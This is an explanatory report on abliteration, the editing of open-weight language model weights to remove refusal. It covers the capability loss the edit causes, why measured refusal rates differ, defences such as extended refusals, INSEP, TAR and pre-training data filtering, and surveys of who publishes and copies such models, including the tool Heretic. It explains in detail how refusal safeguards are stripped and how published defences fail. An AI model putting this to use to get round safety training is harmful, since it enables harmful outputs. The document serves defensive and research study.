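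TruthfulQA is the exception, as its scores fall after the edit in every model family. Its questions deal with misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models learn to refuse. A lower score might mean that the model has lost some knowledge, or that it has become more likely to agree with popular falsehoods. Part of the drop seems avoidable, since Wollschläger and colleagues reduced it by choosing the direction more carefully.

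The loss was larger in a popular abliterated version of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had been downloaded about 216,000 times when it was independently tested in 2026. Its MMLU score was 83.8%, against 84.4% for the original, a difference small enough to be noise. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 5.8 points under one scoring rule and 6.9 under another, more than for any model in the table. The maker describes the method as crude. The tester did not edit the same model more carefully for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the method and how much from its execution. The test also compared only the probabilities that each model assigned to ready-made answers, which is weak evidence of how well it would write its own.

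Young tested a wider range of abilities. The study applied four or five methods of refusal removal to each of ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which produced 42 edited models. The five tests covered knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and writing code. Each edited model's average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and Young treats a difference of one or two points as noise. The loss on a single test could be larger than the average, and one of the OLMo models lost 13.2 points on a coding test. All but one of the 42 edited models also refused significantly fewer harmless requests than their originals.

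A further experiment produced much larger losses. The Gemma and OLMo models in the study rescale a matrix's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the ordinary edit leaves part of the refusal direction in place. Young corrected one of the methods for this in four models, and all four refused less than with the uncorrected edit. But removing the direction more thoroughly lowered a Gemma model's average score over the five tests by 21.4 points, and its score on one coding test by 53. An OLMo model's average fell by 8.1.

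The automated search that produced these edits was supposed to prevent such damage by accepting only edits that barely changed how the model began its answers to harmless requests. Young found that the size of this change did not predict the loss of ability. The shift in the model's probabilities over a whole answer predicted it better, though still only loosely.

An edit can also change a model's judgement without affecting its ability. Fafuła gave the original and edited versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model the same briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and had them bet each week on whether each share price would rise or fall. The originals never refused in 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove. But the edited Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell slightly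 in Gemma and rose in Qwen. None of the four models showed any skill at predicting the market, so a test that scored only accuracy could easily have missed the change. The evidence covers only two pairs of models and one task, so it doesn't establish that edited models would be more optimistic about other subjects, such as a medical diagnosis.

### Why the figures differ

Two models labelled "abliterated" can behave quite differently even when they are made from the same original. Young put 972 harmful requests to a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters and to four edited versions of it. The original refused 89.3% of them. One edited version refused 0.6%, while another refused 90.1%, so that edit had failed. Results also depend on the random point from which the search starts. When Young repeated the search from a different point for ten combinations of model and method, the share of requests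 refused changed in all ten, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2. A result from one edited model is therefore weak evidence about either the method or the original model.

Practitioners may also get better results than experiments suggest. Four of the eight public releases Young tested refused fewer requests than the best version Young had made from the same original model. In one case, the public release refused 1.4% of requests and Young's best version refused 14.0%. Average ability in those four releases stayed within a point of the original.

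The measured refusal rate also depends on the grader. A search for stock phrases will usually count hedged compliance as a refusal, although the user gets the content. On complete responses from Young's edited models, such a search gave a refusal rate 8.4 percentage points higher than that given by WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals. Long answers often contain a late disclaimer, which the search counts as a refusal. When the search covered only the opening of each response, the two graders gave nearly the same average rate, but they still differed by 7 percentage points for a typical model, with either one sometimes higher.

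Graders that agree on ordinary models may agree less on edited ones. Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa between the phrase search and WildGuard fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.39 on the edited ones. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so we can't tell which grader was right. Automated graders can also differ considerably from a human. Sokhansanj tested five language models as graders on the 300 hand-labelled responses, and the weakest agreed with the human about compliance in only 68.3% of cases.

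Even a correct count of refusals doesn't show what the other responses contain. A separate classifier labelled about three quarters of the non-refusals from Young's larger edited models as harmful. Roughly two thirds of the non-refusals from all 42 models had reached the length limit, so only the beginning of each of those answers was graded. Neither classifier checked whether the instructions in the answers would work.

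The choice of requests can reverse a comparison between models. After editing with methods that remove directions, the newer of two Gemma models refused 49.3 points more than the older one with 200 requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points less with 772 requests from public collections.

Model size probably matters more for the quality of an answer than for whether the model gives one. Sokhansanj found no systematic link between size and compliance. In other research that Young cites, edited coding models complied with requests to insert security flaws into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded. A small model and a large one with the same compliance rate can therefore pose very different risks.

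Finally, testing a modified model as distributed may measure the effects of its chat template or quantisation along with those of the edit. One of the edited models that Fafuła downloaded came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła had to discard a complete run and repeat it with the original developer's template. In an earlier pilot, the original and edited models had been quantised differently, and an apparent effect of the edit disappeared when Fafuła compared unquantised versions.

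## How developers try to make released weights resist the edit

A developer can't control an open-weight model after releasing it, so any protection against editing has to be built into the weights beforehand. Some researchers try to make refusal harder to remove. Others try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that less depends on refusal. A developer can also test what a model can do without its safeguards before deciding whether to release it.

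### Longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse with a short formula, such as "I cannot provide advice on illegal activities", whatever the request. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspect that this uniformity makes refusal easy to remove. If a model is about to produce much the same sentence for every harmful request, its activations for those requests may differ from its activations for harmless ones in one consistent way, which the difference in means captures.

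Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to refuse at greater length. Each refusal starts with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines the request and gives a short ethical reason. To write such a refusal, a model has to discuss the subject much as it would for a harmless question. The researchers expected this training to spread refusal over several directions and tie it more closely to the model's ordinary abilities, so that removing one direction would weaken refusal less.

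They used GPT-4o to write such refusals for 4,289 harmful requests, added 5,711 ordinary questions with answers, and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. They then orthogonalised the original and fine-tuned models, choosing the direction that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of responses coherent. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Original, edited | Retrained | Retrained, edited |
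|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The retraining itself lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Editing the retrained models lowered scores by a further 4.6 points for the Llama model and 5.2 for the smaller Qwen model, whereas none of the original models lost more than 1.6 points when edited. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with general ability. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is an exception, since editing it after retraining lowered its score by only half a point.

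The activations also fit their explanation. For the smallest model, the edit reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests by 38% in the original version but only 13% in the retrained one. The averaged direction apparently accounted for less of the difference after retraining.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much of the effect comes from longer refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues compared the retrained models with the originals, but not with models trained on short refusals to the same requests, so the additional safety training may explain part of the result. They also counted every answer their main grader labelled safe as a refusal, so an edited model that wrote the harmless overview without declining could have been counted as refusing. A second grader gave similar rates, between 89% and 95%, but it also judged safety rather than refusal.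 All three models are small. Longer refusals may also annoy users who ask something borderline.

### Obscuring the refusal direction

Other defences interfere with the estimate of the refusal direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes ("aliases") and corrects the matrices that take them as input so that the model behaves as before. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this raised the refusal score after the edit by only 2.16 points. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the score rose by 14.7 points, with a larger loss of ability, but the model still produced harmful output at close to the undefended model's rate.

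*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that plants a strong decoy signal in the network, so that the edit removes the decoy and leaves refusal in place. A developer can add this defence to a finished model without further training, which most other defences need. Young cites a result in which it reduced the success rate of an automated version of the edit on a Llama 3 model from 88.7% to 18%.

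Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that the estimate relies on. They measure how well the direction r separates harmful requests from harmless ones:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average extents of the two sets along r, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the averages were 7.8 and 2.8. If both variances were 1, d would be 25/2, or 12.5. Narrowing the gap between the averages from 5 to 1 would reduce d to 0.5, and the two sets would overlap heavily. Because the formula divides by the variances, shrinking all the model's activations would not by itself lower d.

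At each training step, Brugere and colleagues select the requests that are easiest to separate and adjust the model to reduce d for them. Other terms in the loss penalise departures from the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. The model therefore has to keep refusing in a way that the averaged direction doesn't capture.

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences, not including extended-refusal training, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four attacks that edit weights and one that supplies the beginning of a compliant answer. A classifier scored the harm in the responses from 0 to 1. Because a broken model also scores low on harm, they multiplied 1 minus the average harm by the share of MMLU accuracy retained and by the lowest of three scores, which measure coherence, relevance to the question, and how rarely the model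 refuses harmless requests.

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average harm was slightly lower with refusal aliases than with INSEP, at 0.063 against 0.075. But only 53% of the responses from the model with aliases addressed the question, and it had lost some MMLU accuracy, so its combined score was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model and 0.86 for INSEP.

INSEP averaged 0.80 across all the models, compared with 0.47 for the undefended originals. The other six defences averaged between 0.38 and 0.56, and each scored lower than the undefended original on at least one model. One of them, ReFAT, trains a model to keep refusing while the refusal direction is ablated. Young cites an earlier result in which this kind of training reduced the attack's success rate on a Llama 3 model from 53% to 10%, but ReFAT averaged only 0.39 in the larger comparison. A defence that works well on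 one model in its designers' tests may therefore do little on others.

The same caution applies to INSEP, whose designers ran this comparison. They retrained every competing defence at its published default settings, but the attacks used largely the same requests as INSEP's training. They didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defended model or one who fine-tunes it. They claim only that their method makes attacks that estimate a direction harder.

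Among the models that developers have actually released, Young's November 2026 comparison of older and newer generations found no uniform rise in resistance.

### Training against simulated tampering

Before most of this work on the refusal direction, researchers were trying to protect open-weight models from fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. During training, they repeatedly simulate a short fine-tuning attack, measure how unsafe the attacked model becomes, and adjust the original weights so that the attack achieves less. With θ as the weights, they look for the lowest value of

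a · L₁(attack(θ)) + b · L₂(θ)

L₁ measures how far the attack succeeded, L₂ measures the loss of ordinary ability, and a and b set their relative importance. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the result of an attack would take a lot of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

The choice of L₁ mattered. Training the model to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible raised the error during the first few steps of an attack, but it soon fell again. Training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token eventually made the simulated attack fail from start to finish.

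Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps (updates of the weights). Their main aim was to stop a model from relearning weapons-related knowledge. They also made a version that protects refusal, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes its reported benefit as only marginal.

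Qi and colleagues retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using only the kinds of attack that their designers claimed they could resist. Either defence could fail because of chance variation between runs of the same test. Small changes to the software, the training settings or the format of the test questions also altered the results considerably. A defence can therefore look durable because its designers happened to test it under favourable conditions.

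They still see some value in such defences, since even an imperfect one may make an attack harder. They want designers to say exactly what a defence withstands, as makers of safes can. One rating, for example, certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

A later, broader study, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, and the ninth alters a model's internal representations while it runs. Five of the models were versions of one Llama 3 model with published defences. For each attack, the researchers tried many settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. Every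 model reached at least 0.74 under at least one attack.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But the model with TAR scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, against about 45% for the original. Eight points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. Some helped against a much weaker attack. One of these, Booster, reduced a Qwen model's harm score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 when its settings were tuned. Booster might be useful against careless fine-tuning, but it had little effect against a full-strength attack. Another benchmark, *TamperTest*, tracks safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, because comparing the model only before and after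 can miss how quickly a safeguard fails.

These results concern fine-tuning, and resistance to fine-tuning doesn't imply resistance to weight orthogonalisation. In tests Young cites on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, removing a direction succeeded 79% to 98% of the time despite defences designed for fine-tuning, compared with 99% with no defence. It is also uncertain whether models that resist weight orthogonalisation resist fine-tuning, because Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their comparison. Resistance to both matters because someone who wants to remove refusal can choose either method.

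### Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training

Defences of refusal usually leave the model's knowledge in place. Filtering the pre-training data instead keeps information out of the model, so the model cannot reveal it when refusal is gone. Casper and colleagues point out that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest version removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those it judged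 harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original multiple-choice test was easy to exploit, since always picking the longest answer gave 46% accuracy. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models scored around chance on that version, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects.

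The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times the number withstood by the post-training safeguards in the comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

The experiment did not test weight orthogonalisation. The models had no chat training, so they had no trained refusal to remove. Filtering should still work against the edit, because the edit adds no knowledge.

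Filtering does not prevent a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search engine could get information in the same way, but O'Brien and colleagues note that its user could also search directly, which limits how much the model adds.

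Circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made it harder for the filtered models to use supplied text. Filtering and circuit breaking together worked better than either alone, but they didn't stop every attack. Adding false biology to the training data brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores.

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which models trained on data filtered for toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a technical fact may appear in only a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or willing to attempt a harmful request. Filtering is therefore unlikely to help against abuse that requires only fluent writing, such as harassment.

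Even for knowledge, an attacker might be able to afford to overcome the protection. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. They expect getting suitable data to be the greater obstacle, since the harmless dataset and test they used cost over $200,000 to create. How the cost changes for much larger models is an open question.

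Researchers also disagree about why filtered models resist fine-tuning. The models may simply have more to learn, but slow recovery is not a direct measure of how much information filtering removed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the same model's weights in a different numerical form, without changing its outputs, can alter how quickly it recovers compared with other models.

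In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary pre-training on filtered data with updates that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous material. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one as a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression did more damage to general predictive ability, but the trade-off improved as the models grew. This is early evidence, since the largest models on the market are hundreds of times bigger.

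A developer also has to decide what to filter. Medicine and security research use much of the same material as the harmful uses that developers want to prevent. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that such dual-use information is hard to filter well, but judges filtering safer than relying on current post-training safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that researchers have not established which training content produces which capabilities.

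Developers have said little publicly about how far they have adopted the method. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of sexual content and sensitive personal data, which is not the kind of filtering O'Brien and colleagues tested, and leaves filters aimed at specific harms for future training.

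### Testing as if the safeguards were gone

A developer that cannot make refusal durable can still estimate how dangerous the model would be without it. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and they trained it to solve hacking exercises in which it could write and run code.

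This test is more demanding than removing refusal alone, because the models also received new training and tools. If a developer finds that even the strengthened version falls short of a dangerous level, a model edited only to stop refusals is unlikely to reach it.

OpenAI compared the results with the High level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and with open-weight models that were already available. The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly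 to the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and they say the findings contributed to the decision to publish.

The second standard is weaker than the first because several releases could each add only a little to what was already available but together add a great deal. A fixed threshold avoids this problem if the developer sets it at the right level and the tests measure the right abilities.

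Worst-case testing can also underestimate what an attacker could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues note that their own attacks show only the minimum. OpenAI had advanced training methods and skilled staff, so few attackers could have done better at the time. But the weights remain available as training methods and tools improve, so later attackers might do better.

OpenAI's study went further than was usual at the time. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published a month earlier, found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing them with the safeguards removed. Meta, for example, generally did not report figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, but without the results outsiders could not judge how much a release's safety depended on refusal staying in place.

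## How modified models are packaged, published and copied

An orthogonalised model is an ordinary model file, so people can publish and copy it through the same hubs as the original.

### Why the edit survives export

A released model consists mainly of weight files and a configuration file, which gives the network's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the length of the residual stream vectors. A program that loads the model reads these dimensions, reserves memory for each matrix and fills it with the numbers saved under that matrix's name. The edited matrix W' has the same name and dimensions as W, and the program doesn't compare the numbers with the developer's, so it loads W' in the same way.

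Run-time ablation can't spread this way, because every user would need special software. Some fine-tuned changes come as an adapter, a small separate file that the user combines with the original weights. An orthogonalised model needs neither special software nor an adapter.

People who download an edited model can build on it, because quantising, merging and fine-tuning all start from a model's current weights. These later steps can change how much of the edit remains. The simplest way to merge two models with the same architecture is to average their matrices. In the earlier worked example, averaging W' with the original W gives

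[[1.4, −0.24], [0.2, 0.68]]

The columns of this matrix have components of 1 and 0.4 along r, half those of the columns of W. Merging an edited model with a related unedited model can therefore restore part of the component along the refusal direction. If neither matrix has a component along r, their average has none either. Fine-tuning can also restore the component, because training may change the weights in any direction, but fine-tuning on examples without refusals is unlikely to teach the model to refuse again.

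### What a repository holds

A repository on a model hub is a set of files with a public page. For a language model, the files usually include the weights, the configuration, the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) and the chat template. The page has a description, called the model card, and may give tags, a licence and a link to the base model from which this one was made. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj also retrieved each repository's owner, the dates it was created and last changed, its list of files, and flags for whether it was private, disabled or gated (open only to users who log in and meet the owner's conditions).

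Little of this information shows that somebody has removed refusal. The edit doesn't change the configuration, and the maker can keep the developer's chat template. The licence field contains whatever the uploader entered. A link to the base model shows only that the weights derive from it, as it would for a version fine-tuned to summarise court judgments. The clear signs are in the name, tags and description, all of which the uploader writes. Makers who want an audience have good reason to advertise the removal, but one who wanted to hide it could leave out any mention of it, and a keyword search would then miss the model.

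Comparing the weights of the two versions can reveal the edit. A checksum, a short string computed from a file's contents, will almost certainly differ if even one number has changed. But it can't show what changed, and harmless fine-tuning alters it too. Subtracting one set of weights from the other is more informative. With the simplest version of the edit, the columns of every difference matrix are multiples of the same vector r, a pattern that ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce. However, rounding blurs the pattern, and merging or further training may hide it.

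Information also gets lost as people repackage models. 10a Labs could not determine the base model for 6.3% of the repositories in its survey. Most of these were repackaged copies of models with invented names and no link to a base model. The developer's access conditions can also be lost. Sokhansanj notes that third-party hosts don't necessarily require the login that the original developer does, so users can avoid having their downloads tracked.

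### Quantised copies

The size of a model file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, and about 4 GB at 4 bits. Running the model requires about as much memory as the file, plus some for the conversation, so many laptops can run the 4-bit copy but not the 16-bit original. A model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB, which is still too much for most home computers.

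A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight. Quantising software usually divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each one, so that the 16 values cover the range of weights in that block. If every block of 32 weights has a 16-bit scale, the scales add half a bit per weight, and the 4 GB file grows to 4.5 GB.

Rounding does not undo the edit, although it makes it less exact. Suppose that someone rounds every entry of the edited matrix W' from the worked example to the nearest multiple of 0.2. The result is

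[[0.8, −0.4], [−0.6, 0.4]]

The first column still has no component along r. The second has a component of 0.08, compared with 0.8 before the edit, so a tenth of what the edit removed has returned. In a real matrix, each column has thousands of entries and the rounding errors don't tend to line up with r, so only a small part of them should fall along it.

More than half of the repositories that Sokhansanj collected used GGUF, a format that stores a model in a file suited to home computers. Programs that read GGUF can keep part of the model in ordinary memory when it doesn't all fit on the graphics card, though the model then runs more slowly. Besides the weights, a GGUF file can contain a chat template and system instructions, as Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out. A downloaded file may therefore include text that the program will pass to the model in every conversation.

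Although 4-bit copies were common, the most downloaded models in Sokhansanj's collection were full-precision and 16-bit versions. This may be partly because the study classed every repository without a sign of quantisation as full-precision. People who quantise, merge or fine-tune a model also typically start by downloading the unquantised version, so they probably account for some of the downloads.

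### Who makes the models and who copies them

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models and datasets published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 43 search terms that strongly suggest removed safeguards and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese ones. It also collected every repository from 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific makers. This produced 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted into categories.

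The model rejected 5,367 of them, about 30%, as false positives. The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed redistributions, 547 merges and 178 datasets that 10a Labs calls malicious. An original is a repository whose maker intentionally altered the model's safety behaviour, by any method. A compressed redistribution mainly repackages an existing modified model in a format that is easier to run, usually as a quantised copy.

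The 3,471 originals have 8,164 copies, an average of 2.4 each, but the copies are very unevenly distributed. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that account and those copies, the average falls to about 1.9.

Making modified models and copying them are mostly separate activities. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) published a single model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, an average of nearly 50 each. Some of these accounts specialise, for instance in models from Chinese developers or in fine-tuning on data without refusals. One modified models from 72 base model families in 79 days.

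Three redistributors account for 52% of the copies. The largest published 2,905, or 36% of the total. It describes itself as a team, runs a partly automated process and takes requests from the public. Its request system has about 3,000 discussions. The second published 936 and chose models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". Its profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. The third, with 364, belongs to a student who converts models of all kinds and has published more than 26,000. The student also claims to be part of the largest redistributor's team. If so, one operation made 40% of the copies.

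Smaller redistributors include a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers, and a three-person service that converts them automatically. 10a Labs saw no sign that redistributors coordinate with producers. They don't need to, since producers' repositories are public and anyone can download and convert the models.

A company that sells access to AI models commissioned a modified version of a Mistral model from a well-known producer, who made it by combining fine-tuning with orthogonalisation. Other accounts then repackaged the modified model 73 times.

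Makers modify whichever open-weight models are popular. Over the whole period, 57% of the modified models derived from Western developers' models, most often Meta's Llama family, and 38% from Chinese developers' models. Of the Chinese-derived models whose family 10a Labs could identify, four fifths came from Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of all entries. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a model that size take up 1.5 to 4 GB.

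### How far to trust the survey

GPT-5 classified each candidate once. Nobody compared its decisions with human labels, so 10a Labs can't say how many of the 12,360 repositories were correctly included or how many others it missed. If 300 copies had been misclassified as originals, the true ratio would be 2.7 copies per original instead of 2.4. Only a far larger error would overturn the finding that copies outnumber originals.

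The survey counted repositories, so 12,360 is not the number of distinct models. Two repositories may contain the same weights, and one repository may hold several quantised versions of a model. The ratio of copies to originals also reflects only the time of the survey, which ended in early March 2026, when redistributors had had little time to copy models published in February.

The search method may make production look more concentrated than it is. 10a Labs collected everything from 15 prolific producers but relied on search terms for everyone else, so it probably missed a larger share of the small producers' work. It also didn't cover ModelScope (a Chinese hub), private repositories, or files people share directly.

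10a Labs reports that modified models make up 6% of the student's output, but 364 out of more than 26,000 is about 1.4%. The two numbers may refer to different periods. The totals for copies don't depend on this percentage.

### Heretic and the rise in production

Before November 2025, editing a model in this way required a working knowledge of its internals and assembling the steps in code. Heretic, a free program by the German developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automated the whole process, including decisions that had required an understanding of the method. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*, the program tries many variants of the edit and looks for one that reduces refusals while best preserving the model's other abilities.

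10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, when they made up 55.5% of the month's originals. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

People who used Heretic also tended to publish more models, averaging 4.6 each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals. About 49% of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods.

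Given the timing, Heretic probably caused much of the increase, but probably not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held throughout the period, about 180 of the 338 originals a month came from Heretic and about 155 from other or unknown methods, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may also have been made with Heretic, since the method was not identifiable for 21% of all originals. The earlier figure is also a single average over 22 months, so it would not show any growth already under way.

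Deleted models could make the rise look steeper than it was. 10a Labs dates each repository by its publication on Hugging Face, so a model uploaded in 2024 and removed before the search is missing from the 2024 count. Models uploaded in recent months have had less time to be deleted.

Automation also shortened the time between a model's release and its first modified version. According to Dr. Web's *Sicher?*, Weidmann told the Financial Times that the safeguards of Google's Gemma 4 lasted 90 minutes after its release. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* reports that the newspaper and the AI safety group Alice used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. Neither report establishes how well the modified models performed at ordinary tasks.

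Weidmann ended the project about a year after its release. DonanımHaber reports that on 28 November 2026 he posted a farewell message on GitHub, which hosted the code, saying he was archiving the project and would stop developing it. Police found him dead at his home in Bhopal, India, on the evening of 29 November. Newsbomb's *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»* also reports the announcement but dates it two days before his death, which would be 27 November. The police inquiry was still open at the time of these reports, and Newsbomb reports that nobody had confirmed a link between his death and his work on Heretic.

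Archiving a GitHub repository makes it read-only but does not delete it, so people can still copy the code and continue the work under another name. Weidmann named no successor and suggested that users decide among themselves how to go on. Anyone who continues the work can start from version 2.0, which he released earlier that month.

The end of maintenance could matter more for future models than for existing ones. The ordinary edit was already incomplete in the Gemma and OLMo models that Young tested, and if later models differ in other ways, somebody will have to adapt the software, though that person need not work on Heretic. Clubic's *Ce petit outil open source peut rendre une IA totalement sans filtre* describes a second automated tool, released in March 2026, that people can use without writing code.

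### Why the counts differ

Published figures for modified models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mainly because the people who count them are counting different things.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original modified models | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 |
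| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Repositories with signs of removed safeguards | Up to autumn 2025 | 8,608 |
| Weidmann, in Futurism | Models made with Heretic | November 2025 to May 2026 | Over 3,500 |

Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories include repackaged copies, so the closest figure from 10a Labs is its total of 12,360 less 178 datasets, or 12,182. 10a Labs' later cut-off could account for most of the difference of about 3,600. According to 10a Labs, people were uploading between 879 and 1,077 such models a month by early 2026. However, the two collections don't cover the same set of models. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also describes many models whose makers did not alter refusals, and the study kept repositories when it was unclear whether they held a text-generating model.

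Lin and colleagues found about 11,000 models using another method, a machine-learning system that started from a small set of known examples. Their definition also includes models that never had safeguards.

The counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha (NCITE) found that abliterated models outnumber those modified in other ways. Such a comparison depends on knowing how each maker removed refusal. 10a Labs found no indication of the method for 21% of the originals in its collection, and could establish only the label "abliteration" for another 17%. A count of abliterated models can therefore change considerably depending on how the researcher treats unlabelled ones.

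Weidmann's figure of 3,500 covers only models made with Heretic, yet it is as high as 10a Labs' count of originals made by every method. 10a Labs' monthly rates imply roughly 800 Heretic originals by early March, and about 1,300 by late May if production had continued at the same pace. Weidmann's figure may include repackaged copies, or production may have accelerated in the spring. Futurism does not explain how he arrived at it.

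### Why downloads are not users

In May 2026, Weidmann put total downloads of models made with Heretic at 13 million. By the end of November, his figure had risen to more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of a report by the German publisher heise. Neither number is independently confirmed in these reports, and download counts don't measure how many people used the models.

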